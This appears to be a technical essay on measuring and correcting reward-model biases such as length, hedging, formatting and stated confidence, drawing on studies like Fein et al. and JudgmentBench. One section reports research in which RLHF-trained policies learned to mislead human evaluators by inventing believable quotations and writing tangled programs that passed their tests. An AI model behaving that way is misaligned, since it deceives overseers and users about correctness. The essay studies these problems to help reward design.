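Suppose a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass, and all three as possible influences on a hiring decision. To find the direct effect of being Catholic, a researcher would hold belief and attendance fixed. But if these are part of being Catholic, it's unclear what is left to have an effect. Modularity also implies that Catholicism would stay the same if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead.

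Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions data. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status, so changing that association would change the category. The usual diagram leaves this out because it shows sex as a separate trait that causes people to choose certain departments.

Similarly, an answer's thoroughness consists of the points it covers, the exceptions it mentions and its supporting detail, so it cannot change while all of these stay the same.

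The objection doesn't rule out experiments on single answers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic may never go to Mass, and object only to drawing conclusions about the category from such people. A reward model scores one response at a time, so designers can delete an exception from a thorough answer and measure the change in score without claiming anything about thoroughness in general. The argument also applies only to features that constitute the category, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't try to settle which features those are. Someone who says that length is part of quality therefore has to argue for it. That would be hard, because a short answer can often do everything a longer one does.

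The objection is stronger for features whose meaning depends on convention. "Great question!" may express interest when one answer opens with it, but if every chatbot opened with it, it would probably stop expressing anything. Designers who tested the phrase one answer at a time would miss this loss of meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recommend that researchers draw diagrams of what constitutes a category before they debate what counts as discrimination. Designers could likewise list the features that make up quality before they run any tests, so that nobody mistakes one of those features for a side effect.

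### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers on text classifiers call two very different kinds of feature spurious. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" doesn't determine a review's sentiment by itself, but a model that ignored it would misread many reviews. The paper shows that it matters in practice which kind researchers try to remove.

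They separate these cases with two probabilities. For a feature A and a label such as "good answer":

PN = P(the label would change if A were replaced, given that A is present and the label applies)

PS = P(the label would apply if A were added, given that A is absent and the label doesn't apply)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS is the probability of sufficiency. Both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. Suppose removing the hedges from 100 good, hedged answers would make 70 of them bad, while adding hedges to 100 bad, unhedged answers would make 10 of them good. Hedging then has a PN of 0.7 and a PS of 0.1, whereas an irrelevant feature has a low PN and a low PS.

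Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which would be 0.9 for hedging. Under this definition, even a highly spurious feature can be one that a good model has to use. They admit that the definition may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any feature.

Their experiments used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to a quarter of the examples and linked to one of the labels. They then trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on data in which neither feature predicted the label. They removed each feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly deleting whatever allowed a simple classifier to detect it.

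Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but removing word overlap caused a large drop on sentence pairs that share many words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The drop was largest on these pairs and smaller overall. Word overlap became much harder to detect only after about 300 rounds of deletion, which may also have removed other useful information. Still, the result is a good reason not to remove a model's information about a feature just because the feature can mislead it.

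Reber and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of RATE, but RATE doesn't test whether a feature is necessary for quality. The distinction between necessary and unnecessary features may help explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected their reward models for lists. Some good answers need lists, so teaching the models to penalize lists in general was bound to cause some errors.

Replacing a necessary feature, such as the word "not", should change a model's prediction, so the change is no sign of error. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the feature alone is enough to produce the prediction, using examples that all have the feature but differ in their correct labels. For a reward model, designers could compare two hedged answers, one about a disputed fact and one about a settled fact, and check whether hedging raises the score of both.

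Such tests can also mislead, because the examples have to differ in other ways too. In its usual test data, RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of the sentence pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first. On a set built specially from such pairs, it was right on only 56.2%. The special set used constructions such as the passive voice in ways that were rare in training, so some of the model's errors may have had little to do with overlap.

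### When lawyers judged pairs with the lengths reversed

An experiment in JudgmentBench, the study of lawyers' judgements, shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. Claude's higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Lawyers chose the higher-level answer only about two-thirds of the time, so they weren't simply picking the longer one, but length could still have influenced them.

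Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. The table shows how often the lawyers preferred the excellent answer.

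| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer longer | Excellent answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To interpret the drop, Yang and colleagues assume that reversing the lengths reverses the contribution of length, L, and leaves the contribution of everything else, M, unchanged:

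70.3% = 50% + M + L

43.7% = 50% + M − L

This makes L about 13.3 percentage points and M about 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues warn that this calculation doesn't separate length bias from substance, and all three reasons why an edit can fail may apply here. Rewriting to a word count may have changed the answers in ways unrelated to length. The extra words may have contained analysis useful to a client. Completeness was also one of the six dimensions that defined the quality levels, so an answer that covered more points was better by the study's own standard. A better rewriting tool would solve only the first problem.

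In the original pairs, lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with no clear trend. This could reflect a habit of favouring whichever answer is longer, or useful content with diminishing returns, so the size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right either.

The experiment still limits how large the bias could be. A preference for length itself contributed nothing if the lawyers responded only to useful content in the extra words, and all 13.3 points if those words were worthless but harmless. On the same assumptions, bias explains between none and about two-thirds of the original advantage, before allowing for sampling error. The upper limit also requires that the rewriting didn't make the weaker answers worse, since that would have hidden some of the bias.

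### Testing length without holding quality fixed

Designers can learn more about a reward model because they control which words go into each answer. For example, they could take a 100-word answer about boiler pressure and write two longer versions. One would add 100 words that repeat the instructions, and the other would add 100 words of useful facts, such as the correct gauge reading and what it means if the pressure soon falls again.

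| Version | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 2.0 |
| Original with padding | 200 | 2.7 |
| Original with useful facts | 200 | 3.2 |

Splitting length into padding and facts removes much of the ambiguity. If the designers had just told a language model to double the answer's length, they might have measured an effect anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2, depending on what it added. Replacing the padding with facts raises the score by 0.5 at the same length, so the reward model responds to content.

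The same scores put bounds on the direct influence of length, w, which is the amount that 100 extra words add to the score regardless of what they contribute to quality. Repetitive padding doesn't improve the answer and may make it worse, so w is at least 0.7. The facts do improve it, so w is at most 1.2. The designers only had to agree that the padding doesn't help and that the facts do, without finding two equally good answers.

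This argument assumes that better quality never lowers the score and that w is the same for both kinds of text. The second assumption could be wrong if the reward model rewards repetition. The designers can check this by trying other padding, such as a long preamble, and repeating the test on other prompts.

They can also look for contexts where adding length doesn't improve quality. Suppose a user asks for the correct boiler pressure in one sentence, and the designers add the same 100 words of facts to a correct one-sentence reply. The facts are true, but the reply no longer does what the user asked, so it hasn't improved. If its score rises by 0.9, then w is at least 0.9 on this prompt. If w is the same on both prompts, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.2.

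A fall in the score would reveal much less than a rise. If the longer reply scored 0.5 lower, the extra words might still have raised the score by 0.7 while the failure to follow the instruction lowered it by 1.2. Designers should also try several kinds of prompt, since a request for one sentence differs from an open question in more ways than how useful extra detail is.

These designers can reject the reward for padding without knowing the exact value of w, because a gain of 0.7 for repeating the instructions is an error on any plausible view of quality. But they shouldn't train the reward model to ignore length or always prefer the shorter answer, because adding useful facts also made the answer longer. They could instead train it on pairs that rank the original above the padded version but below the version with useful facts.

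## Whether a feature adds predictive power on tasks with checkable answers

On some tasks, such as doing sums or writing programs that must pass tests, designers can check whether an answer is correct. If they defend a preference for long answers by saying that long answers are more often right, they can compare how often long and short answers are correct. But a reward model may already have better evidence of correctness than length, so they also need to find out whether length helps predict correctness beyond that evidence.

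### A requirement from psychological testing

Psychologists call this added value incremental validity. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the idea to Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a psychological test has to do more than beat chance. A test for use in clinics, schools or hiring should improve on predictions from information that people collect anyway, such as a brief case history and a short interview, and ideally on predictions from cheaper tests too. A 1984 review by Garb, for instance, found that adding videotapes of interviews to the transcripts did not improve assessments. The tapes surely contained information about the patients, but the useful information was already in the transcripts.

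For a reward model, let Y be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let Z stand for the substantive measures already in use, such as a score for whether each step of a calculation follows from the one before, and let A be the feature. Designers fit two predictors of Y, one from Z alone and one from Z and A together, and compare them on fresh responses. One way to compare them is by log loss, where p is the predicted probability that a response is correct:

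L = average of −[Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)].

Log loss is high when a predictor gives a low probability to what actually happened. The incremental predictive validity of A is the reduction in loss,

L(Z) − L(Z, A).

With unlimited data and the best possible predictors, the reduction is zero exactly when the feature and correctness are independent among responses with the same Z. Another measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. The AUC depends only on how the predictor ranks responses, so a feature can make the probabilities more accurate without changing the AUC.

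A feature can also improve prediction because responses with it are more often wrong. A reward for the feature therefore passes the test only if, at the same Z, responses with the feature are more often correct than responses without it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a feature as spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once we know the prompt and the response's other features. The definition is relative to a particular collection of responses, so a feature can be spurious in one collection and informative in another.

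### A gap of 20 points that adds nothing

Suppose designers check 400 responses to math problems and divide them into two bands by a substantive quality score. Half the responses have the feature, such as a tidy summary at the end.

| Quality score | Correct with the feature | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 of 150 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Low | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
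| All | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Within each band, knowing whether a response has a summary doesn't help predict whether it is correct. Responses with summaries are correct 70% of the time overall, and the rest 50%, because three-quarters of those with summaries are in the high band, compared with a quarter of the others.

| Information used to predict correctness | Log loss | AUC |
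|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate of 60% | 0.673 | 0.500 |
| Feature | 0.652 | 0.604 |
| Quality band | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| Quality band and feature | 0.587 | 0.708 |

Whether the summary feature adds predictive power depends on the baseline. It lowers the loss by 0.021 and raises the AUC by 0.104 over a baseline with no information about the response, but it adds nothing once the quality band is known. Designers who already have the quality score therefore can't use the 20-point gap to justify rewarding summaries.

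A noisy baseline can make a worthless feature look useful. Suppose the quality score puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong band. The recorded high band now contains 130 responses with summaries, 77% of them correct, and 70 without, 63% of them correct. The recorded low band shows a similar gap, 57% against 43%. Summaries still add no information about correctness once true quality is known, but they now help identify which responses the score has misplaced.

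Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often this misleads researchers. In their example, swimming pool deaths are correlated with ice cream sales because both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days of data and adjusted for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4 (the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real temperature). Ice cream sales still predicted deaths, with a correlation of 0.33. When they adjusted for the recorded temperature instead, the correlation vanished. Over 10,000 repetitions, adjusting for the ratings produced a false finding 92% of the time.

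More data makes this worse, because a large sample makes even a small leftover correlation statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 observations, fairly weak correlations and a respectable reliability of 0.8, researchers would wrongly find added predictive power 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Designers with tens of thousands of graded responses should look at the size of the improvement and check whether it shrinks when they measure quality more carefully.

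A useful feature can also appear to add nothing because the baseline already includes it. If Z is a judge model's overall rating, and the judge rates answers higher for showing the working, then the working may not improve predictions beyond Z even though it is good evidence of correctness. The baseline should consist of measures that designers can defend separately, such as whether the equations match the problem.

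### Length and hedging in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on tasks with checkable answers. Four were recent and ranked at or near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

For the length test, the researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, picked one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the same model rewrite the correct one to be much wordier. In the resulting triplets, the concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

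The stated target was that length should make no difference to the score when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never makes a wrong answer win. It did not require reward models to ignore length everywhere. A reward model that meets this target should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model preferred the correct answer, before and after a correction for length.

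| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model scored 83.7% mostly by choosing the longer text, which happened to be the correct one. When the answers had similar lengths, it did no better than chance. By contrast, padding a correct answer made the four newer models more likely to prefer the wrong one, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 points.

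Fein and colleagues blame overcorrection, because the newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare versions of the same model trained with and without the curation. The rewriting may also have introduced muddled steps that deserved a lower score.

The newer models penalise length in some settings, but on RewardBench 2, which covers a broader range of prompts, their scores still rose with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). That may be because the longer responses were better.

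The researchers tested hedging on four sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They phrased each answer two ways, "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". They wanted a reward model to rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct answer, the hedged incorrect answer and the plain incorrect answer. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. This result is much more direct evidence about hedges than the correlation in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*.

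The researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so in this experiment a hedge contained no information about correctness. But if people and language models hedge more when they know less, a reward model could have learned from ordinary responses that hedged answers are more often wrong. The experiment shows that the penalty for hedging is large enough to make correct answers lose, but not whether hedging would add predictive power in the responses the models learned from.

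Fein and colleagues' target is also stricter than incremental validity. Suppose a reward model can't fully check a calculation, and correct solutions state their units more often than incorrect ones with the same quality score. Incremental validity would allow a reward for stating units, but Fein and colleagues' target would not, because two equally correct solutions would get different scores. This conflict disappears when the reward model can recognise correctness directly, because stating units then adds no predictive power.

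### Removing a direction

The correction in the table works on the reward model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over the verbose correct answers and again over the concise correct ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) p,

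which removes whatever part of the representation lies along that direction. If the final layer computes the score as w · h, the correction subtracts (p · h)(w · p). It therefore changes the score most for responses that lie far along the direction, and not at all if the final layer ignores the direction.

The length correction closed most of the gap for four of the five models but barely reduced it for Skywork-Llama-8B. A similar correction for hedging nearly eliminated the hedging penalty, leaving differences of between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction. The researchers accepted losses of less than five points, which is generous because only about five points separated the top five models in the ranking.

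Choosing the best answer is closer to how developers use reward models. When the researchers had each reward model pick one of 64 attempts at each new GSM8K problem, the length correction raised the average share of correct picks only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A reward model can have a clear bias on specially built triplets without losing much accuracy on answers a language model produces.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on questions where they had identified the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confidence had partly tracked whether it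 identified the correct answer, and the full correction weakened that link. Applying half the correction left the model's correlation unchanged.

Agreement with the user was even harder to correct. When the researchers tried to stop reward models from favouring answers that repeated a user's mistake, the models also became less likely to favour answers that agreed with a user who was right. When users are often right, agreement is evidence that an answer is correct, so designers can't treat it simply as noise.

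### Predictive until rewarded

A feature can add predictive power and still be a bad thing to reward. Suppose that, among 100 answers with the same quality score, 60 are correct. A confident tone appears in 48 of the correct answers and 16 of the incorrect ones, so confident answers are correct 75% of the time and the others only 33%. Tone therefore adds a lot of predictive power. But if developers reward it, the policy can learn to sound confident in all 100 answers without getting any more of them right. Confident answers would then be correct 60% of the time, the same as the overall rate, and tone would no longer help predict which answers are correct.

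In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical responses and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when the response was poor. After ordinary reinforcement learning against such a reward model, policies generally answered more questions correctly, but their stated confidence became less accurate and less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

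The damage can be avoided. Leng and colleagues also trained a reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on responses that annotators chose and to low confidence on those they rejected. Policies trained with it were better calibrated than policies trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model, and about as accurate.

Where designers can check answers, they can reward honest confidence directly. Suppose the policy states a probability c that its answer is correct, and designers subtract the Brier penalty, (c − Y)², from its reward, where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c = p. The policy therefore does best by stating the true probability, and gains nothing from a confident tone alone. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for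 confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small language model trained with rewards based on this penalty was well calibrated, while reward schemes that leaned towards overconfidence tended to produce overconfident models.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a broader feature, how convincing an answer is. In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge whether a story answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the share of outputs they judged correct rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, but actual correctness barely improved.

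People also became worse at spotting errors. On problems the policy got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the story task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained policy invented more believable quotations and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

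Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The policy's copy of the story was also too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup.

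Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model and a newer language model, giving both the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, or test the other reward model, though they found that roughly a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. They don't dispute that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people.

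The two studies together suggest that a convincing style is most likely to stop predicting correctness when the policy has few other ways to raise its score. In the original setup, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so better rhetoric was almost the only way to score higher. With the full story, the policy could raise its score by being right. Designers should therefore be more cautious about rewarding a feature when the reward model has little other evidence of correctness, which is also when the feature is likely to add the most predictive power.

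Designers should also repeat the test on the trained policy's outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that shifts the policy towards another bias, even if the designers know the true reward of every response in the set. Designers can tell the two apart by adding responses from the trained policies and tracking several features in them. If confident answers are no longer more likely to be correct after training, the original reason for rewarding confidence doesn't apply.

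### Features worth having in a wrong or right answer

A feature can also deserve a reward even if it adds nothing to the prediction of correctness, because correctness is only part of quality. A tutor who politely tells a student that her proof fails is no more correct than one who says so with a sneer, but nearly any designer would prefer the polite one.

Readability has a similar value, and it also helps people find mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that the trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than those it wrote before training. In one example, both versions were wrong, but evaluators could easily locate the error in the clearer program. For the tangled one, they had to rely on their own tests, and the program passed them all. A reward for readable code could be worthwhile even if readable programs were no more likely to be correct.

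With hedging, following the test could even lead designers to reward the wrong behaviour. If a policy says "I'm not sure" exactly when its answer is more likely to be wrong than right, the hedge strongly predicts error, and a reward model built to predict correctness would penalise it. The policy would learn to drop the hedge, and users would lose their warning. Fein and colleagues' preferred ranking avoids this mistake by placing a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one. The hedge makes users less likely to rely on the wrong answer.

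Incremental validity is therefore best used to check one defence of a sensitivity, that the feature is evidence of correctness. If designers reward length because they believe longer solutions are more often right, a well-run test showing that length adds no predictive power removes that reason. Designers who reward length because students learn more from a full explanation need to measure what students learn.

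### From mathematics to advice

Most of the evidence comes from questions with short, checkable answers, but many users want open-ended advice. A test on mathematics produces two kinds of finding, one of which applies more readily to such advice.

Findings about what changes a reward model's score carry over fairly well from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended ones, because the same network scores both. Fein and colleagues derived their hedging correction from short factual answers and then applied it to RewardBench 2. In 257 cases where the correction changed which response a reward model preferred, a judge model rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain on average, 3.29 compared with 2.40 on a ten-point scale. The direction they removed evidently represented something more general than one stock phrase. The length correction carried over less well, and the researchers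 derived a new one for open-ended prompts instead of reusing the one from GSM8K.

Findings about what predicts correctness carry over less well to tasks such as giving advice, where the same feature may serve a different purpose. Extra words don't make a sum more correct, but a longer answer about a baby's fever may include when to call an ambulance. Length may therefore add predictive power for such advice even if it adds none on GSM8K. Hunsley and Meyer report a related warning from psychologists that a test's added value depends on how common the outcome is, so a result from one setting may not hold where success is much rarer or more common.

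A change to the reward can look harmless on one kind of checkable question and reduce accuracy on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small policy against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty for each token. Responses became shorter, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, where it had to write its own answers. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

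A result on mathematics is most likely to hold for advice if the feature serves the same purpose in both, answers go wrong in similar ways, and the baseline measures mean the same thing. Word-for-word repetition probably meets these conditions, since it doesn't make a calculation or a medical claim any truer. Added detail usually doesn't meet them.

Designers can test the parts of advice that they can check. For example, they could have pharmacists check the doses in 1,000 answers about children's medicines, then see whether a confident tone predicts a correct dose among answers that cite sources of the same quality. This would be better evidence about medical advice than any result from GSM8K, but it would not catch answers that give a parent the correct dose when the child should be taken to hospital.

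## Accepting the direction of an influence but not its size

Designers may endorse the direction of an influence but not its size. For example, they may want a reward model to favour numbered steps in a repair guide, but object if the numbering counts for more than whether the repair works. The invariance criterion can't settle such a case because it doesn't specify how much a real improvement should add to the score.

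### Direction, size and shape

The direction of an influence is whether the score rises or falls when the feature is added, and its size is how far the score moves. Features that come in amounts, such as length, also have a shape, which is how the effect changes as the amount grows. Let s(n) be what n hundred extra words add to the score of a short answer. The influence could be

- linear, such as s(n) = 0.2n
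- saturating, such as s(n) = 0.5(1 − e^(−n/2))
- good up to a point, such as s(n) = 0.24n − 0.04n².

| Extra words | Linear | Saturating | Good up to a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 800 | 1.60 | 0.49 | −0.64 |

An experiment that adds 100 words can't distinguish these three reward models. Most designers would probably want something like the third for everyday advice, where detail helps until the reader has to hunt for the answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that earlier corrections for length either ignored the shape of the relationship between length and reward or assumed it was a straight line. It trains a small extra model to fit the curve. The fitted curve describes how the reward model behaves, so designers still have to decide which curve they would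 accept.

A verdict of "bias" or "not bias" leaves out the size and shape of an influence. Wang and colleagues call a rewarded feature a bias if the judge model prefers answers without it more than half the time. By that rule, a reward of 0.05 points is a bias if the judge prefers answers with the feature 49% of the time, but a reward of 5 points isn't if the judge prefers them 51% of the time, even though the second reward model is much further from the judge's preferences. Calling an influence a bias also implies that it should be removed, when the designers may only want to make it smaller.

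### Stating a size as a win rate

Few designers could say whether a list should raise a response's score by half a point or two points. They can more easily say how often a response with a list should win against an otherwise equal response without one, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts between score differences and win rates. The table shows the average score changes that Wang and colleagues measured for formatting in Skywork-V2-8B, along with the win rates calculated from them using the formula.

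| Feature | Broad prompts: change in score | Win rate | How-to prompts: change in score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | 60% | +1.04 | 74% |
| List | +0.02 | 50% | +2.30 | 91% |
| Link | −0.84 | 30% | −0.10 | 48% |
| Opening such as "Sure" | −0.48 | 38% | −0.86 | 30% |
| Italics | −0.60 | 35% | −0.74 | 32% |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 | 27% | −0.64 | 35% |
| Emoji | −2.20 | 10% | −1.48 | 19% |

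Suppose the designers think that about 60 out of 100 readers would choose the list if two how-to guides gave the same instructions, and they want the score to reflect that. They would then endorse a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The measured lead on how-to prompts is 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.02 to 2.58, so they accept the direction of the influence but want it reduced to less than a fifth of its size. The average effect on broad prompts is 0.02 ± 0.14, so they wouldn't need to reduce it there.

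These win rates are accurate only if the reward model is well calibrated, so that when one answer leads by 2.30, annotators choose it about 91% of the time. Doubling every score would leave the reward model's ranking of answers unchanged but turn the 91% into 99%. Designers can check the calibration by collecting new comparisons in which one answer leads by about 2.30 and counting how often people choose it. If they choose it only 75% of the time, the list's influence is smaller than the formula gives. A reward model that is well calibrated on ordinary comparisons can still be badly calibrated on pairs that differ only in layout.

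Converting an average score difference to a win rate can also mislead, because individual differences vary widely around the average. If a list added nothing to half the guides and 4.6 points to the other half, the average lead would still be 2.30, but the win rates would be 50% and 99%, which average to about 75%. Converting each pair's difference before averaging is safer.

A win rate also doesn't show when the size of an influence matters. If developers keep the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal guides, the one with the list wins every time, whether the list adds 0.41 points or 2.30. The size matters when something else favours the other answer, or when training balances the score against staying close to the starting model. In the second case, a size that is safe under weak selection may not be safe under strong selection.

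### Stating a size as an exchange rate

Designers can also ask how much correctness a feature can outweigh. If a list adds w points and correcting a wrong step adds c, the list offsets w/c wrong steps. If c is 1.5, a list that adds 2.30 points offsets about one and a half wrong steps, so a guide with a mistake in it can outscore a correct guide in prose just by numbering its steps. A list that adds 0.41 points offsets only about a quarter of a wrong step, which isn't enough to make up for the mistake. Doubling every score doubles both w and c, so the ratio doesn't depend on calibration in the way a win rate does.

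The RM-Bench benchmark tests such trades directly. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), it contains pairs of better and worse answers, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones.

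*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that Skywork-V2-8B chose the better answer in 97.0% of Easy comparisons, 95.0% of Normal ones and 86.5% of Hard ones. In Hard comparisons the style favored the worse answer, which lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points from Normal. The reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained from the language model Gemma 2 9B scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%, so it chose the worse answer in more than half of the Hard comparisons.

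They then reweighted the training data explicitly to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. A model that relies on style gets some Easy comparisons right only because of style, and it will get those wrong as it relies on style less. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's errors on the three kinds of comparison, gave more weight to pairs that moved the errors in the desired direction, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on Easy, rose by 14.2 on Hard and hardly changed overall. The model still did 17 points better on Easy than on Hard, so the retraining reduced the influence of style without eliminating it. The researchers chose the direction of the change and a setting for its strength, but didn't ask anyone how large the remaining influence should be.

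RM-Bench doesn't show whether a reward model should prefer lists when both answers are correct. A model could get every comparison right in all three groups and still give the list a 60% or 90% win rate when the answers are equally good. A designer who mainly wants to keep style from beating correctness could accept either rate.

### What the corrections aim for

Researchers have proposed many ways to correct for length and formatting. Each one assumes a target size, though the papers don't always state it.

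The simplest target for the size of an influence is zero. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* trains a reward model on pairs that differ in length but have similar content, and on pairs that differ in content but have similar length, to teach it to judge content independently of verbosity. The researchers chose that target, and it is reasonable if the similar content is equally good at both lengths.

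Dubois and colleagues (2024) also aimed to reduce the influence of length to zero, but they did so to compare chatbots fairly when a judge model favours long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes their method as fitting a regression that predicts which answer wins, then removing the term for length. The resulting "length-controlled win rate" estimates how often a chatbot would win if length gave it no advantage. Dubois and colleagues made this choice as benchmark builders, partly because the adjusted rate agrees better with human preferences. But if longer answers tend to be more complete, removing the length term can also remove credit for completeness.

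Hu and colleagues argue that judge models don't respond to length itself. They split an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers length-independent properties such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which tends to grow with length. They assume that quality is the sum of the two, and measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much unpredictable material the answer contains given the instruction.

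In one experiment, each of GPT-4's answers was pasted three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The judge model preferred the tripled answers to the originals less than half the time. In another experiment, answers to a prompt that asked for detail beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. The judge was also GPT-4, so the experiments show what one language model rewards, which may not be what readers want.

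On this account, designers could endorse the influence of length as far as it reflects useful information. The account sets no upper limit, though, since more information always raises quality if desirability stays the same. To represent an influence that is good up to a point, it has to count the excess as a loss of desirability. AdapAlpaca, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built from this account, compares each answer with a reference answer from the same range of lengths, which removes the credit for extra information along with the credit for extra words. Their target for the total effect of length is therefore close to zero, even though their own analysis gives a reason to keep part of it.

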